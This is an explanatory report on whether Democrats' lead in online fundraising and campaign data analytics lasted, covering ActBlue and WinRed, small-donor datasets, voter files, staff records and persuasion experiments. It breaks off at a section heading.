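A Republican had the first well-known success with online giving. After John McCain won the New Hampshire presidential primary in February 2000, supporters gave more than $1 million through his website in about two days. But he lost the nomination to George W. Bush, who had plenty of large donors.

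Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, was the first candidate to raise large sums online. He collected nearly $15 million in the third quarter of 2003, a record for a Democrat at the time, much of it in small online gifts. Dean lost the nomination, but other Democrats took up the method. Barack Obama raised about half a billion dollars online for his 2008 campaign.

These campaigns did not depend on ActBlue. Hillary Clinton did not use it in 2016, while her rival Bernie Sanders used it to raise more than $200 million. Democrats in general turned to it after that. In the 2012 cycle, it handled only 2.9% of the money that individuals gave to federal campaigns and committees. The Democratic lead in adopting shared platforms was therefore shorter than the fifteen years between the founding of ActBlue and its Republican equivalent, and shorter than the Democratic lead in raising money online.

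Republicans noticed the problem early. An article headlined "Where is the Republican ActBlue?" appeared while Bush was still president. Several attempts to build one failed, mainly because Republicans preferred competition among for-profit firms. Each firm served only some Republican candidates, and a donor who had saved a card with one firm could not give with one click to a candidate who used another. David Karpf told the Center for Public Integrity that Republicans announced a rival to ActBlue every election cycle.

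WinRed launched in June 2019, several months late, after long negotiations over who would control it and who could use the party committees' donor lists. President Trump's campaign and the party's leaders backed it, and its website described it as the product of years spent studying ActBlue.

At launch, WinRed charged 3.8% plus 30 cents per gift, while ActBlue charged 3.95%. The fee on a $20 donation was $1.06 at WinRed and 79 cents at ActBlue. WinRed was cheaper only for gifts above $200.

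### What 340 million gifts reveal

Until ActBlue grew, researchers knew little about small donors, because campaigns report small gifts only as a lump sum and don't have to name the donors. Platforms such as ActBlue are legally "conduits", which pass money to a recipient the donor has chosen and must report every gift, however small, with the donor's name, address, occupation and employer. A donor who gives $10 through ActBlue therefore appears by name in public records, while one who mails the candidate a $10 check does not.

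Bouton, Cagé and colleagues (2022), in *Small Campaign Donors*, used this rule to build a dataset of all 340 million individual contributions in federal records from 2005 to 2020. They used the notes attached to conduit gifts to identify the campaign that received each one. The records contain no donor ID numbers, so they treated two gifts as coming from the same person if three of four details (first name, last name, street and zip code) matched exactly and the fourth nearly did. This gave about 30 million donors.

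The $200 limit for small donors applied to each committee separately, so a person who gave $100 to each of fifty candidates would still count as a small donor.

| | 2006 cycle | 2020 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions on record | 5.2 million | 195 million |
| Average contribution | $292 | $60 |
| Median contribution | $60 | $15 |
| Small donors on record | About 50,000 | 14.5 million |
| Large donors on record | 1.3 million | 5.4 million |

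Most small donors who gave in 2006 are missing from the records because they gave directly to campaigns, so the 290-fold increase in recorded small donors overstates the real growth. To check how much of the growth was real, Bouton and colleagues compared the money small donors gave in 2020 with all the unnamed gifts that candidates reported in 2006, the most that small donors could have given that year. The 2020 figure was three to four times as large.

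The dataset is much less useful for comparing the parties. It shows small donors only for Democrats before 2020, because Republicans had no large conduit. The number of recorded contributions almost quadrupled between the 2018 and 2020 cycles, partly because WinRed made small Republican donors visible for the first time. The dataset therefore can't show how far Democrats were ahead in small donors before WinRed, or whether the gap narrowed afterwards.

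Small donors, at least on the Democratic side, give in bursts. About 5.5% of their contributions in the 2020 cycle came within three days of the death of Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, compared with 1.7% for large donors. They also give less strategically. Large donors gave 2.9% more to a candidate in a close race than to one in a safe race, while for small donors the difference was 1.0% and not statistically significant. Small donors outside a candidate's district mostly gave to nationally famous Democrats or to people running against Republicans they disliked.

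Advertising brings in small donors too. An additional 1,000 Democratic television ads in a county raised small donors' contributions to Democratic candidates by 6.3% of the average, and Republican ads lowered them. But television ads brought in donations worth 4.5% of their cost. Bouton and colleagues estimate a financial return of close to 59% for ads on Facebook and Instagram. Either party can buy those ads, so the method is easy to copy.

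### Has the gap survived WinRed?

Each platform publishes flattering figures about itself. ActBlue's *The Surge Before the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that "small-dollar donors" gave $833 million from July to September 2026, its best quarter outside a presidential year. But that total covers everything ActBlue processed, including gifts at the legal maximum and $180 million for state and local campaigns. The average gift was only $44, but the share of the money that came from large gifts can't be determined from an average.

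WinRed claims to be "building a durable advantage" for Republicans. It reports $5.6 billion in donations over three election cycles, including $1.8 billion in 2024. That leaves $3.8 billion for 2020 and 2022, an average of $1.9 billion a cycle. WinRed therefore raised slightly less in the 2024 presidential cycle than its average for the previous two, even though one of those was a midterm. These figures seem inconsistent with its claim of "growing grassroots financial support."

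WinRed also reports that House candidates raised 30% more in total while their average donation fell from $38 to $23, so the number of donations must have more than doubled. WinRed presents this as "more donors", but some of the increase may be repeat donations, because recurring donors grew by 125% and one person who gives $10 a month makes twelve donations a year.

Outside counts that include both parties are better evidence. The table uses figures from the Center for Public Integrity for 2018, Campaigns & Elections' *Republicans Have a Small-Dollar Donor Problem. Can They Fix it?* for early 2025, and the election data site VoteHub, as reported in Raw Story's *‘Just apocalyptic’* (2026). The last row comes from Nir and Singer (2026) in *Morning Digest*, a newsletter that covers congressional elections from a Democratic point of view. The counts are based on campaign and platform reports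 to the FEC.

| Period | What is counted | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic dollars per Republican dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Individuals' gifts to House and Senate candidates | – | – | More than 2 |
| January–March 2025 | Average raised by House members from gifts too small to itemize | – | – | 2 |
| January 2025–June 2026 | Money processed by ActBlue and WinRed | $1.93 billion | $750 million | 2.6 |
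| January 2025–September 2026 | Gifts under $200 to congressional candidates | $588.7 million | $140 million | 4.2 |
| July–September 2026 | All money raised by House and Senate candidates | $499 million | $194 million | 2.6 |

(ActBlue's own announcements imply a higher total than VoteHub's, about $2 billion in the single year to June 2026. The likely reason is that ActBlue counts state campaigns and nonprofits as well as federal campaigns.)

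The rows measure different things, so they can't show whether the lead grew. They also leave out the 2020, 2022 and 2024 cycles, when the gap may have narrowed for a time. But Republicans had used WinRed for four years by June 2023 and for two full cycles by November 2024. Democrats were still far ahead in 2025 and 2026 on every measure in the table, so their lead in online money passes the two-cycle test. It passes more easily if we count from before 2019, since Republicans were already raising money online through other firms.

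The 2018 and 2026 midterms are useful to compare because Donald Trump was president and Democrats were out of power in both. In 2018 Republicans had no shared fundraising platform. By 2026, all Republican senators and 97% of the party's House members were using WinRed, according to the company. Yet Democratic candidates raised more than twice as much as Republicans in both years. Republicans were evidently able to copy the tool, but doing so did not close the gap.

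### What keeps Democrats ahead

Supporters of the head-start explanation can point to email lists, which take years to build. When WinRed launched, Republican digital strategist Eric Wilson told the Center for Public Integrity that even the best platform in the world would raise nothing for a campaign that was not growing its list. Habit probably matters too. According to ABC News' *Democrats see voter enthusiasm in fundraising haul from small-dollar donors* (2026), the Democratic National Committee (DNC) reported in October 2026 that about one in five of its donors was giving for the first time, so about four in five had given before.

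But if old lists were the main cause, the Democrats' national committees should have benefited most, because they keep their lists from one cycle to the next, and they were short of money. By April 2026 the Republican committees and the large outside groups allied with them had raised more than their Democratic counterparts, according to Michigan Public's *Democrats dominate midterm fundraising, but Republicans have a huge cash advantage* (2026). Those totals include large gifts, so they don't rule out a Democratic lead in small ones. Still, the Democratic advantage was in candidates' accounts, and many of those candidates were running for the first time.

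VoteHub's figures give another reason to doubt that the Democratic lead came from a head start online. Gifts under $200 made up 44% of the money Democratic candidates raised and 34% of what Republicans raised. Checks of $2,500 or more made up 25% of the Democratic money and 37% of the Republican money. Combined with the small-gift totals in the table, these shares imply that Democratic candidates also raised roughly twice as much as Republicans in large checks. A head start with small online donors doesn't explain that very well. Widespread enthusiasm for Democratic candidates, or anger at Republicans, would explain both leads.

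#### Anger at the party in power

Mike Hahn, a Republican digital consultant, told Campaigns & Elections in May 2025 that "it's really hard to fundraise when you've won everything". Small donors' response to Ginsburg's death fits his view, and so does the declining response to conservative fundraising letters in the 1980s, once Ronald Reagan was president. Wilson disagreed, arguing that the party in power controls the agenda and should be able to raise money from its successes.

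The DNC's own figures support the anger explanation less than one might expect. It raised $10.25 million from small donors in September 2026, and the increases it reported imply that it raised about $6.9 million in the same month of 2014, $6.8 million in 2018 and $8.7 million in 2022. Democrats held the presidency in 2014 and 2022, yet they raised no less in those years than in 2018, when they were angry with Trump. One month at one committee is not much evidence, and angry donors may have preferred to give to candidates. Inflation also accounts for more than half of the increase since 2018.

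#### Education and age

Democrats may lead in online giving because the people most likely to give online are also the most likely to vote Democratic. Bouton and colleagues found that 40.6% of small donors had managerial, professional or similar jobs that usually require a lot of education, compared with 17.4% of the adult population. College graduates have moved towards the Democrats over the past decade, which would have given the party more potential donors even without early adoption of online fundraising.

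This evidence is partly circular, because most of the small donors in the dataset are Democrats, and their education may reflect their party rather than their willingness to give. Large donors are a better check, since the dataset covers both parties' large donors throughout, and 55.9% of them had such jobs. So education does seem to be correlated with giving. The dataset does not record age. Earlier research on Sanders's 2016 campaign, which Bouton and colleagues cite, found that his small donors were younger than his larger ones, but he was unusually popular with young people.

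#### Trump's personal pull

Trump has been by far the most successful Republican at raising money from small donors. His joint fundraising committee received one in eight dollars that WinRed processed in the second half of 2025, when he was not a candidate, according to AlterNet's *Trump's 'massive war chest' remains unmatched*, which summarizes a Politico analysis. If Republican donors are more loyal to him than to the party, their money won't reach most Republican candidates.

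This may explain why Republicans trailed by more than four to one in small gifts to congressional candidates but by 2.6 to one in the platforms' totals. It can't explain the gap in those totals, because WinRed's total already includes what Trump raised there.

#### Aggressive solicitation

A campaign can damage its donor list by asking for money too often. In 2020 Trump's campaign used donation forms with boxes already ticked, which turned one gift into a weekly one unless the donor noticed, and it later refunded large sums. Wilson told Campaigns & Elections that many donors were tired of constant emails and texts, but he saw this as a problem for both parties. The DNC says it now sends fewer emails, and the Democratic group EMILY's List offers fewer messages to people who give at least $15 a month.

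Fatigue could reduce the value of the list a party has built up, even as the list grows. But nobody has published a comparison of how fast the two parties' lists lose value, so it is hard to say how much of the gap fatigue explains.

Wilson's preferred explanation for the lead was coordination. After Senator Cory Booker spoke on the Senate floor for 25 hours in 2025, Democrats across the party used the speech to raise money. Wilson said that Republicans had the technical ability to do the same but lacked the will. If he is right, Republicans could copy this coordination too, and the Democratic lead has lasted because they haven't, much as Democrats once neglected direct mail.

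Starting early probably helped Democrats build their lists and the habit of giving, but comparing 2018 with 2026 can't separate that effect from the effect of being out of power, since Democrats were out of power under the same president in both years. The size of the lead in 2026, including in large checks, suggests the political mood accounted for a good deal of it. Several years of comparable figures under a Democratic president would be a better test.

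### The investigations of ActBlue

A platform that handles nearly all of a party's online donations is also a single point of failure. Republicans have accused ActBlue of having weak fraud controls that let foreigners give money illegally to American campaigns. ActBlue denies wrongdoing, and Democrats call the investigations into it an attack on their fundraising.

House Republicans say internal documents show ActBlue knowingly loosened its controls. In June 2026, its chief executive, Regina Wallace-Jones, invoked the Fifth Amendment before a House committee. The amendment protects her right not to give answers that might be used against her, and invoking it is not evidence of guilt. The BL:UF's *Republicans Say ActBlue Covered Up Foreign Donations* reports that ActBlue cites its own forensic review in reply and that neither side has proven its case in court.

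The pressure on ActBlue has eased since the midterms, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *GOP Investigations of ActBlue Face Uncertain Future*. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sued ActBlue in April. In June a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that he could not proceed because he had sued in retaliation for ActBlue's work for Democrats. Paxton dropped the suit after losing his Senate race, and the case closed on November 23. The House inquiry is still formally open, but Democrats will control the committees that run it from January.

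The Justice Department's criminal investigation was also still open on November 30, 2026, long after the 180-day deadline Trump had set for the department to report its findings. It is unclear whether prosecutors will bring charges.

If the government shut down or restricted ActBlue, the Democrats could lose much of their lead in online giving, which would be a case of control of a channel. The investigations don't seem to have deterred many donors so far, since ActBlue had its record quarter while they were under way, though it might have raised even more without them.

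### Did the money win seats?

Democrats won the House easily in 2026, but they did not have more money overall. Trump had a $400 million war chest, Elon Musk spent heavily, and a Supreme Court ruling made it easier for party committees to help candidates who were short of funds. Punchbowl News, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Dominate Fundraising in Q3* (2026), reported that Democratic candidates' money let them compete with this spending. Many vulnerable House Republicans had more cash than their opponents for the last weeks of the campaign, according to Roll Call's *‘Red to Blue’ Democrats rake in more than GOP rivals* (2026).

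A dollar buys more airtime for a candidate than for an outside group because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rates in the 60 days before a general election, while outside groups pay whatever the station charges. Small online gifts go mostly to candidates, so dollar totals understate how much airtime they buy.

In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat James Talarico raised $75.3 million in gifts under $200, and his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, raised $5.4 million. The main Republican outside group for Senate races spent more than $124 million on advertising for Paxton. A poll in mid-October had Talarico ahead by two points, and he won. His small donors may have made the difference in a race that close. But Democrats won every statewide office in Texas that year, so he may have won because of the national mood, which also brought in donations.

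The election forecaster G. Elliott Morris calls donations from a candidate's own state a strong predictor of results. People give to candidates they are excited about and then vote for them, so the link doesn't show that the money wins votes. VoteHub warned that campaign finance is not the clearest guide to who will win.

Small donors also send a lot of money to races where it can do little to change the result. Bouton and colleagues give the example of Amy McGrath, the Democrat who challenged the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell in Kentucky in 2020. She attracted donations from all over the country but lost by almost 20 points.

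## Staff records, voter databases and the lead in data analytics

Campaigns use voter files to decide whom to contact beyond their own donors, and both parties have collected information about every American voter, according to Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data*. A lasting advantage in data analytics would therefore have to come from better information in one party's file or from people who use it better.

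### How a voter file works

Each state keeps an official list of registered voters so that only eligible people vote and nobody votes twice. The list usually gives each person's address and date of birth, and sometimes a phone number. It also shows whether the person voted in past elections, but not for whom.

According to *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014), campaigns supplement official voter records with census figures for the voter's neighborhood, past election results for the precinct, and their own records of who has donated, volunteered, opened emails or answered the door. They also buy current phone numbers, because the official ones can be 20 years out of date. Phone numbers matter because a volunteer reaches 10 to 15 people an hour by phone but only two to four by knocking on doors. David Nickerson ran experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and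 Todd Rogers co-founded the Analyst Institute, which tests campaign methods for progressive groups.

Statistical models then give each voter three kinds of score. A behavior score estimates the chance that the voter will do something, such as vote or donate. A support score, from 0 to 100, estimates the chance that the voter prefers the campaign's candidate. A responsiveness score estimates how much contact from the campaign would change what the voter does.

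To produce support scores, analytics companies survey thousands of people on the file every week, look for patterns that link their answers to the other information on file, and apply those patterns to everyone they didn't survey, according to *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A support score of 50 means that the model can't predict which side a voter is on, not that the voter is undecided. Responsiveness scores require an experiment. The company shows a message to a random part of the sample and compares their answers with the rest of the sample's.

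Support scores matter because a reminder to vote helps whichever candidate the voter prefers. If a reminder raises someone's chance of voting by *r*, and the chance that this person supports the campaign's candidate is *s*, then on average:

Net votes gained per reminder = r × (2s − 1)

Suppose a reminder raises turnout by *r* = 2 percentage points. If a campaign sends a thousand reminders to people with a support score of 90, its candidate gains a net 16 votes. The candidate gains nothing if the recipients have a score of 50, and loses a net 8 votes if they have a score of 30. Only controlled experiments can measure *r*.

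Campaigns know much more about their own supporters than about their opponents'. Nickerson and Rogers report that two to three times as many voters have support scores of 99 or 100 as have scores of 0 or 1, because a campaign can see who donates to its own side but not who donates to the other. So a party that starts early mostly learns about its own supporters, which doesn't stop the other party from learning about its own.

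### Records that both parties can use

In *Hacking the Electorate*, the political scientist Eitan Hersh argues that public records set the limit on what campaigns can know about voters. He examined the databases campaigns used from 2008 to 2014 and surveyed thousands of campaign workers who used them.

His main example is the Obama campaigns' effort to get young people to vote. Nearly every state makes registered voters' ages public, so the campaign could find a 20-year-old woman in rural Ohio and call her. Without that record, it might have had to canvass college towns and would have missed her. Supporters of gay marriage were also likely to vote for Obama, but nobody had a list of them, so the campaign couldn't target them in the same way.

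Some states record each voter's party, and campaigns there concentrate on getting their own partisans to vote. In other states, campaigns are more likely to choose whom to contact by neighborhood, and so miss supporters who live among opponents.

Consumer data, such as magazine subscriptions and car purchases, add surprisingly little to campaigns' predictions about voters. The *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), given to the Senate Judiciary Committee, uses the example of boat owners. They tend to be Republicans, but a campaign that knows someone is a 55-year-old white man in a wealthy, Republican-leaning seaside town already expects him to be a Republican. Nickerson and Rogers agree that most consumer data do not improve predictions once a model includes people's past behavior.

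If the best predictors are public, a party that starts late can get them from the states, including records of who voted in elections before it had a database. Federal law first required states to keep those records electronically in 2002, so both parties gained easy access at about the same time.

A campaign that adopts the technology late can't get its rival's records of contacts with voters. Nickerson and Rogers think most of the useful information a campaign collects comes from people's direct dealings with it. That information is especially useful for finding donors and volunteers, so Hersh's argument applies best to predicting turnout and party support.

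### The Republican lead, 1964 to 2004

The Democrats moved first. For the 1960 election, party leaders backed the Simulmatics Corporation, which used old polls of 100,000 people to sort voters into 480 types and then estimated how each type would react to issues such as John F. Kennedy's Catholicism. But by 1964 the Democrats had almost no systematic research program, according to Janda's *Innovations in Information Technology in American Party Politics Since 1960*.

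The Republicans then led for about forty years. The RNC got its own computer in 1977, several years before the DNC. In 2000 the RNC had fifteen people working on internet technology and the DNC had three. The Republicans also built a national voter file, later known as Voter Vault, which grew out of their early work in direct mail, so what they had built up with one technology gave them a start in the next.

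President George W. Bush's 2004 re-election campaign used this file with models that predicted individual voters' views. It also gave volunteers online tools for organizing their precincts. The communication scholar Daniel Kreiss writes in Culture Digitally's *Political Prototypes* that staff in both parties agreed that the Republicans dominated that year. John Kerry's equivalent operation collapsed in key states.

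The forty-year lead was a series of leads in different technologies. It would easily pass the two-cycle test, but the party with the larger permanent staff may simply have moved first each time. From 1952 to 1977, the Republican National Committee averaged 204 employees and the Democratic National Committee averaged 132.

### The Democrats overtake, 2005 to 2012

When Howard Dean became chairman of the DNC in 2005, his staff found the national voter file in disarray. Each state party kept its own records. Iowa's went back more than a decade, while some states had little more than a list of registered voters.

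Dean's staff proposed that the national party clean the state parties' files and pay for a new database in return for being allowed to combine the data. The work cost about $6 million. The resulting system, VoteBuilder, let Democrats at every level share data from one campaign to the next, and all the major Democratic presidential candidates used it in 2008. Separately, a company called Catalist built a voter database for Democratic and progressive groups.

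Janda, citing Kreiss, reports that the Republicans had fallen behind by 2008. They had built their national file earlier, on older technology, and saw little reason to replace a system that had just helped them win. The Democrats, who built theirs later, took the lead within about four years.

The best evidence on the size of the Democratic lead comes from staff records. Kreiss (2016), in *Prototype Politics*, traced the careers of 629 people who worked in technology, digital media, data or analytics on presidential campaigns, including primary campaigns, from 2004 to 2012. Of these, 507 worked for Democrats and 123 for Republicans, counting one who worked for both. Kreiss and two graduate students found the staffers in campaign finance filings and other public records, then used LinkedIn to see where they had worked before and afterwards. He also interviewed more than 60 staffers.

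The table gives his figures for the general election campaigns.

| Campaign | Staff found | Mainly from technology or data firms | Mainly from other businesses | Had worked on an earlier campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush 2004 (R) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kerry 2004 (D) | 34 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| McCain 2008 (R) | 15 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Obama 2008 (D) | 131 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Romney 2012 (R) | 87 | 7 | 34 | 22 |
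| Obama 2012 (D) | 342 | 48 | 58 | 72 |

Kreiss argues that people who move into politics from other fields, especially technology, bring new methods with them. Obama's 2012 campaign had far more of them than Mitt Romney's. But 47% of Romney's staff came from technology or other businesses, compared with 31% of Obama's, so the difference was mainly in the number of people hired. (The shares are rough, because Kreiss could not assign many staff to one field.)

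Staff numbers are also an imperfect measure of ability. Kreiss found only six such people on the 2004 Bush campaign, although he considers it the most technically innovative campaign that year. The party and its consultants probably did much of the work, and a campaign that hires a firm instead of its own staff looks smaller in these records. Early staff may also be harder to trace because LinkedIn was new.

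After their campaigns, 65 of the Democratic staff (13%) founded 67 firms and other organizations by May 2014, while 14 of the Republicans (11%) founded 15. Democrats founded more mostly because they had more staff. The total still matters because these firms keep skilled people working for the party between elections. Dan Wagner, Obama's chief analytics officer in 2012, founded Civis Analytics, and more than a third of the campaign's 54 analytics staff joined him.

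### Did better data help Obama win in 2012?

Obama's 2012 campaign built a program called Narwhal that merged data from its online, fundraising and field operations. The campaign had email addresses for 20 million supporters, up from 13 million in 2008. The Kerry campaign had 3 million in 2004.

The RNC's review after the election concluded that Democrats had "the clear edge on new media and ground game" and had used it to turn out their margin of victory. A losing party has reason to favor that explanation, because it can buy better software before the next election but can't control the economy. Obama also led Romney for almost the entire race. Nickerson, who had worked on the campaign and so had more reason than most to overstate the value of big data, told The Intercept (2015) that nobody could quantify how much it had added.

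### Why the Republicans did not reinvest

Kreiss points out that the Democratic lead persisted over two presidential elections. Political scientists such as Larry Bartels and Bruce Bimber had expected any gap between presidential campaigns to be small or short-lived, because each side copies the other. The persistent lead also counts against Karpf's out-of-power theory, since the Republicans lost the White House in 2008 and still had not caught up by 2012.

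Kreiss thinks that parties reinvest after losing an election they believe they should have won. Democrats felt that way about 2004, and they found a model to follow in Dean's online campaign. Thirteen people who had worked for Dean or for Wesley Clark, another candidate that year, founded 18 firms and organizations.

The Republicans had won in 2004, and an analytics staffer on Romney's campaign told Kreiss that "a sense of complacency frankly sets in across the right". Even Republicans never treated their 2004 campaign as a model, partly because its staff did not publicize what they had done. John McCain's defeat in 2008 didn't end the complacency, because the financial crisis and an unpopular president seemed to explain the loss. Some Republican consultants started Rebuild the Party to close the digital gap, but abandoned it in early 2010. Kreiss argues that Republicans began to change course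 only after Romney's defeat in 2012.

This explanation is more persuasive than a simple rule about being out of power, and it fits Dewey's change of mind about television after 1948, an election that most people had expected him to win. Its weakness is that Kreiss judges which defeats were painful partly by how the party reacted to them. A better test would be to ask party staff right after an election whether their party should have won, and then see how much the party invests.

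### Trump's late start in 2016

By 2016 the Republicans' closest equivalent to the Democrats' shared system was an organization called the Data Trust. Republican campaigns could choose whether to give it data, while Democratic campaigns updated a common file as they worked. If a volunteer for Bernie Sanders recorded a voter's new address, every Democratic campaign could see it immediately, according to AdExchanger's *Democrats Have High Expectations For 2016*.

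The article relies mostly on Democratic vendors, who had an interest in praising their own products. One also claimed that young technologists tend to be progressive, which, if true, would help Democrats whichever party adopted the technology first. Andy Barkett, a former chief technology officer of the RNC, estimated that building a system to turn Trump's new voters into a lasting source of data would take six months, which would have been a month too late for the election.

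Trump won anyway, with help from the platforms where he advertised. Facebook had offered presidential campaigns dedicated staff since 2012, and these staff advised on strategy as well as selling advertising, according to the Campaign for Accountability's *Partisan Programming* (2018). For *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication*, Kreiss and McGregor interviewed staff at Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft, along with people who had run candidates' digital operations. The firms helped campaigns decide which voters to target and what to show them, and they hired people with backgrounds in each party to work with that party's candidates, as Endeavors' *Hashtag Politics* explains.

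Trump's campaign had invested little in its own digital operation during the primaries and relied heavily on this help. His digital director, Brad Parscale, said he wanted to learn "every single secret, button, click, technology" that Facebook offered, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Derailing Democracy*. VICE News reports that Hillary Clinton's campaign turned down similar offers because it preferred to use its own staff. Kreiss wrote for BuzzFeed News that Trump's small team probably benefited more from the platforms' help than Clinton's large one did.

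The interviews show that a late starter could quickly borrow expertise that its rival had spent years building, at least for online advertising, but they can't show how many votes this was worth. Hoferer and colleagues assume in their mathematical model of the 2016 election that Clinton's campaign had no targeting tool at all, which is hard to accept given its large in-house operation.

If the Republicans began rebuilding in earnest after 2012, the two-cycle test falls in November 2016. The Democrats still seem to have had the better system for sharing data then, but nobody measured any resulting gain in votes or money, or any saving in costs, so it does not count as a lasting advantage. Kreiss's count ends in 2012 and vendors' opinions are a poor substitute for one, so there is no firm basis for saying which party had the better data in 2024 or 2026.

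### What is known about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, worked for Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Trump's. It exploited the data of 87 million Facebook users, according to Ryan's *Christopher Wylie warns Congress of “resegregation of society that’s catalyzed by algorithms”*. An academic at Cambridge University supplied this data, and the firm combined it with commercial data it had bought. The UK's information commissioner investigated and concluded that the firm was not significantly involved in the 2016 Brexit referendum, according to Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO*.

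It is much less clear that the data gave Trump an edge. The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said in 2016 that it used personality predictions to choose messages for Cruz. For example, the firm might look for likely voters of uncertain loyalty who cared about gun rights and were low in neuroticism.

Hersh told the Senate committee that most of this was not new and probably didn't work. Campaigns can't easily tell who is persuadable, and someone open to a message one day may not be the next. Personality is also hard to predict from Facebook likes. Campaign models that predict which voters are Black or Hispanic are wrong 25% to 30% of the time, and personality should be harder to predict than race.

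When few voters have a trait, a model can pick out more people without it than with it. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 voters are highly neurotic, and a model identifies 60% of them but also wrongly picks out 20% of the others. The campaign would then send its message to 12,000 of the right people and 16,000 of the wrong ones. Hersh's experiments suggest that voters dislike messages meant for another group.

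Christopher Wylie, the firm's former research director, told Congress that it had "weaponized" data. Hersh noted in his later answers to the committee that Wylie had produced no experiments or validation studies showing that the methods worked, although he was the person most likely to have them. Trump's victory doesn't show that they worked either.

Hersh stressed that he was uncertain, since outsiders did not know exactly what the firm had done. He wanted Facebook to let independent researchers study its data. He also thought some Facebook data could be useful, especially users' own descriptions of their politics in states that don't register voters by party.

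### How digital campaigning spread in other countries

The political scientist Rachel Gibson found that digital campaigning in the UK, Australia, France and the United States developed in four phases, according to UKRI's *The Internet, Electoral Politics and Citizen Participation in Global Perspective*. Parties first experimented with the internet, then settled on standard ways of using it, then used it to build communities and organize activists, and finally used it to mobilize individual voters directly.

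According to the Social Market Foundation's account of a talk by Gibson, campaigns in the United States used digital tools as early as 1992, and all the major British parties had basic websites for the 1997 election. American parties were ahead of British ones, but a website could hardly give one British party a lead over the others, since they all had one by 1997.

Gibson's phases describe how campaigning changed as a whole, so they are weak evidence about how long one party stays ahead of another. But they suggest why leads keep appearing. A party that has caught up on websites can fall behind again when campaigns turn to mobilizing individual voters, because that takes different data and skills.

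### What a rival could copy

The table sorts the parts of data analytics by what a rival needed to match them.

| Part | What a rival needed | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Official voter records | Access to the states' lists | Common to both sides |
| Database software | About three years and $6 million, in the Democrats' case | Copyable tool |
| Advertising tools and platform advice | A budget and a willingness to accept help | Copyable tool |
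| Trained staff and the firms they founded | Several elections' worth of hiring | Partly an accumulated asset |
| Records of a party's own contacts with voters | Years of contacts | Accumulated asset that needs constant updating |
| Agreements to share data | The consent of state parties and candidates | Slow to copy, for political reasons |

Kreiss would object to calling the software copyable, because he argues that parties can't buy much of what they need off the shelf or assemble it quickly, and that it breaks down without maintenance. That is a good reason to expect a rival to need more than one election to catch up. But between 2005 and 2008, the Democrats went from a national file in disarray to the better of the two parties' systems.

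The staff networks seem easier to build than Kreiss's account implies. Only 72 of the 342 people on Obama's 2012 technology team had worked on an earlier campaign. Republicans went from 15 technology staff on McCain's campaign to 87 on Romney's four years later. Kreiss argues that newcomers are useful only alongside experienced people who understand politics. Eleven people worked on technology for Obama in 2008, moved to the party or its organizing arm for the 2010 midterms, and then joined the 2012 campaign. Another 22 joined the 2012 campaign from the party without having worked on the 2008 one. A small group like this could matter a great deal for as long as the party kept paying for it.

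A party's own contact records are the part of its data that a rival can't buy, but they go out of date as people move, change their phone numbers and change their minds. An old record of someone volunteering is still useful, but an old note that someone was undecided is of little use. The advantage therefore depends on campaigns continuing to canvass and passing on what they learn. The Democrats had arranged for campaigns to pass this information on by 2008, while the Republicans still left it largely to each campaign in 2016.

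## Controlled experiments on how many votes a better tool is worth

Voter files and statistical models help a campaign choose whom to contact, but the contact itself has to win the vote. If a phone call changes nobody's mind, a better list of persuadable people wins no votes, even if the party spent years building it. The effect of contact therefore limits how large an edge better data or software can give.

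Controlled experiments measure how many votes a tool adds. Suppose a campaign has a list of 20,000 voters, and a computer picks 10,000 of them at random for canvassers to visit. If 50.6% of the visited voters support the candidate on election day and 50% of the others do, the visits added about 0.6 percentage points. The national mood, the news and the rival's campaign reached both groups alike, because the rival doesn't know who is in which group and so can't respond to one of them alone. The experiment therefore measures roughly what a campaign gains from a tool before its rival answers, which is about the most that an adoption lead could be worth.

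An experiment's setting matters a great deal because campaigns can't pay voters to listen. In a survey experiment, researchers usually pay people to watch an ad or talk to a chatbot, then question them immediately. In a field experiment, a campaign contacts people in their ordinary lives. Survey experiments are cheaper and have produced most of the striking results about AI.

### A television campaign that wore off in a week

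In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers decide at random when and how heavily it advertised. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) report in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that the experiment used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The researchers randomly assigned the week the ads began in 18 media markets, each an area served by the same stations. Every day, interviewers asked voters about the candidates without mentioning the ads.

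Perry's standing against his opponents was 4.73 points better in the weeks when his television ads ran, according to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. A week later the difference was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The heaviest advertising raised his standing by about 6 points while it ran, and the radio ads had no significant effect.

J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, points out that the ads look cheap if you ignore how long the effect lasts. A 5-point shift among Texas's 14 million voters is 700,000 people, and a week of the heaviest advertising cost about $3 million, or less than $5 per person. But the effect had vanished before the March primary. A campaign can't accumulate persuaded voters the way it accumulates donors' names. If one party advertised on television for years before its rival did, it would learn how to make good ads, but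 most of the opinions it changed would probably change back.

Airing more TV ads than the rival in the last two months of a race seems to win some votes. The evidence comes from comparing neighboring counties in the same state whose residents watch stations in different markets, so that one county sees more of a party's ads than the other. The ads were not assigned at random, and a campaign might advertise more where its private polls look promising. Comparisons across more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018 suggest that one airing had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the Senate and the House as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for lower statewide offices, such as attorney general.

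Voters know little about candidates for those offices, so they can still learn something new from an ad. If the same is true of newer tools, an early adopter would gain most in races that get little attention, although campaigns in those races can rarely afford to experiment.

### Canvassing, phone calls and mail

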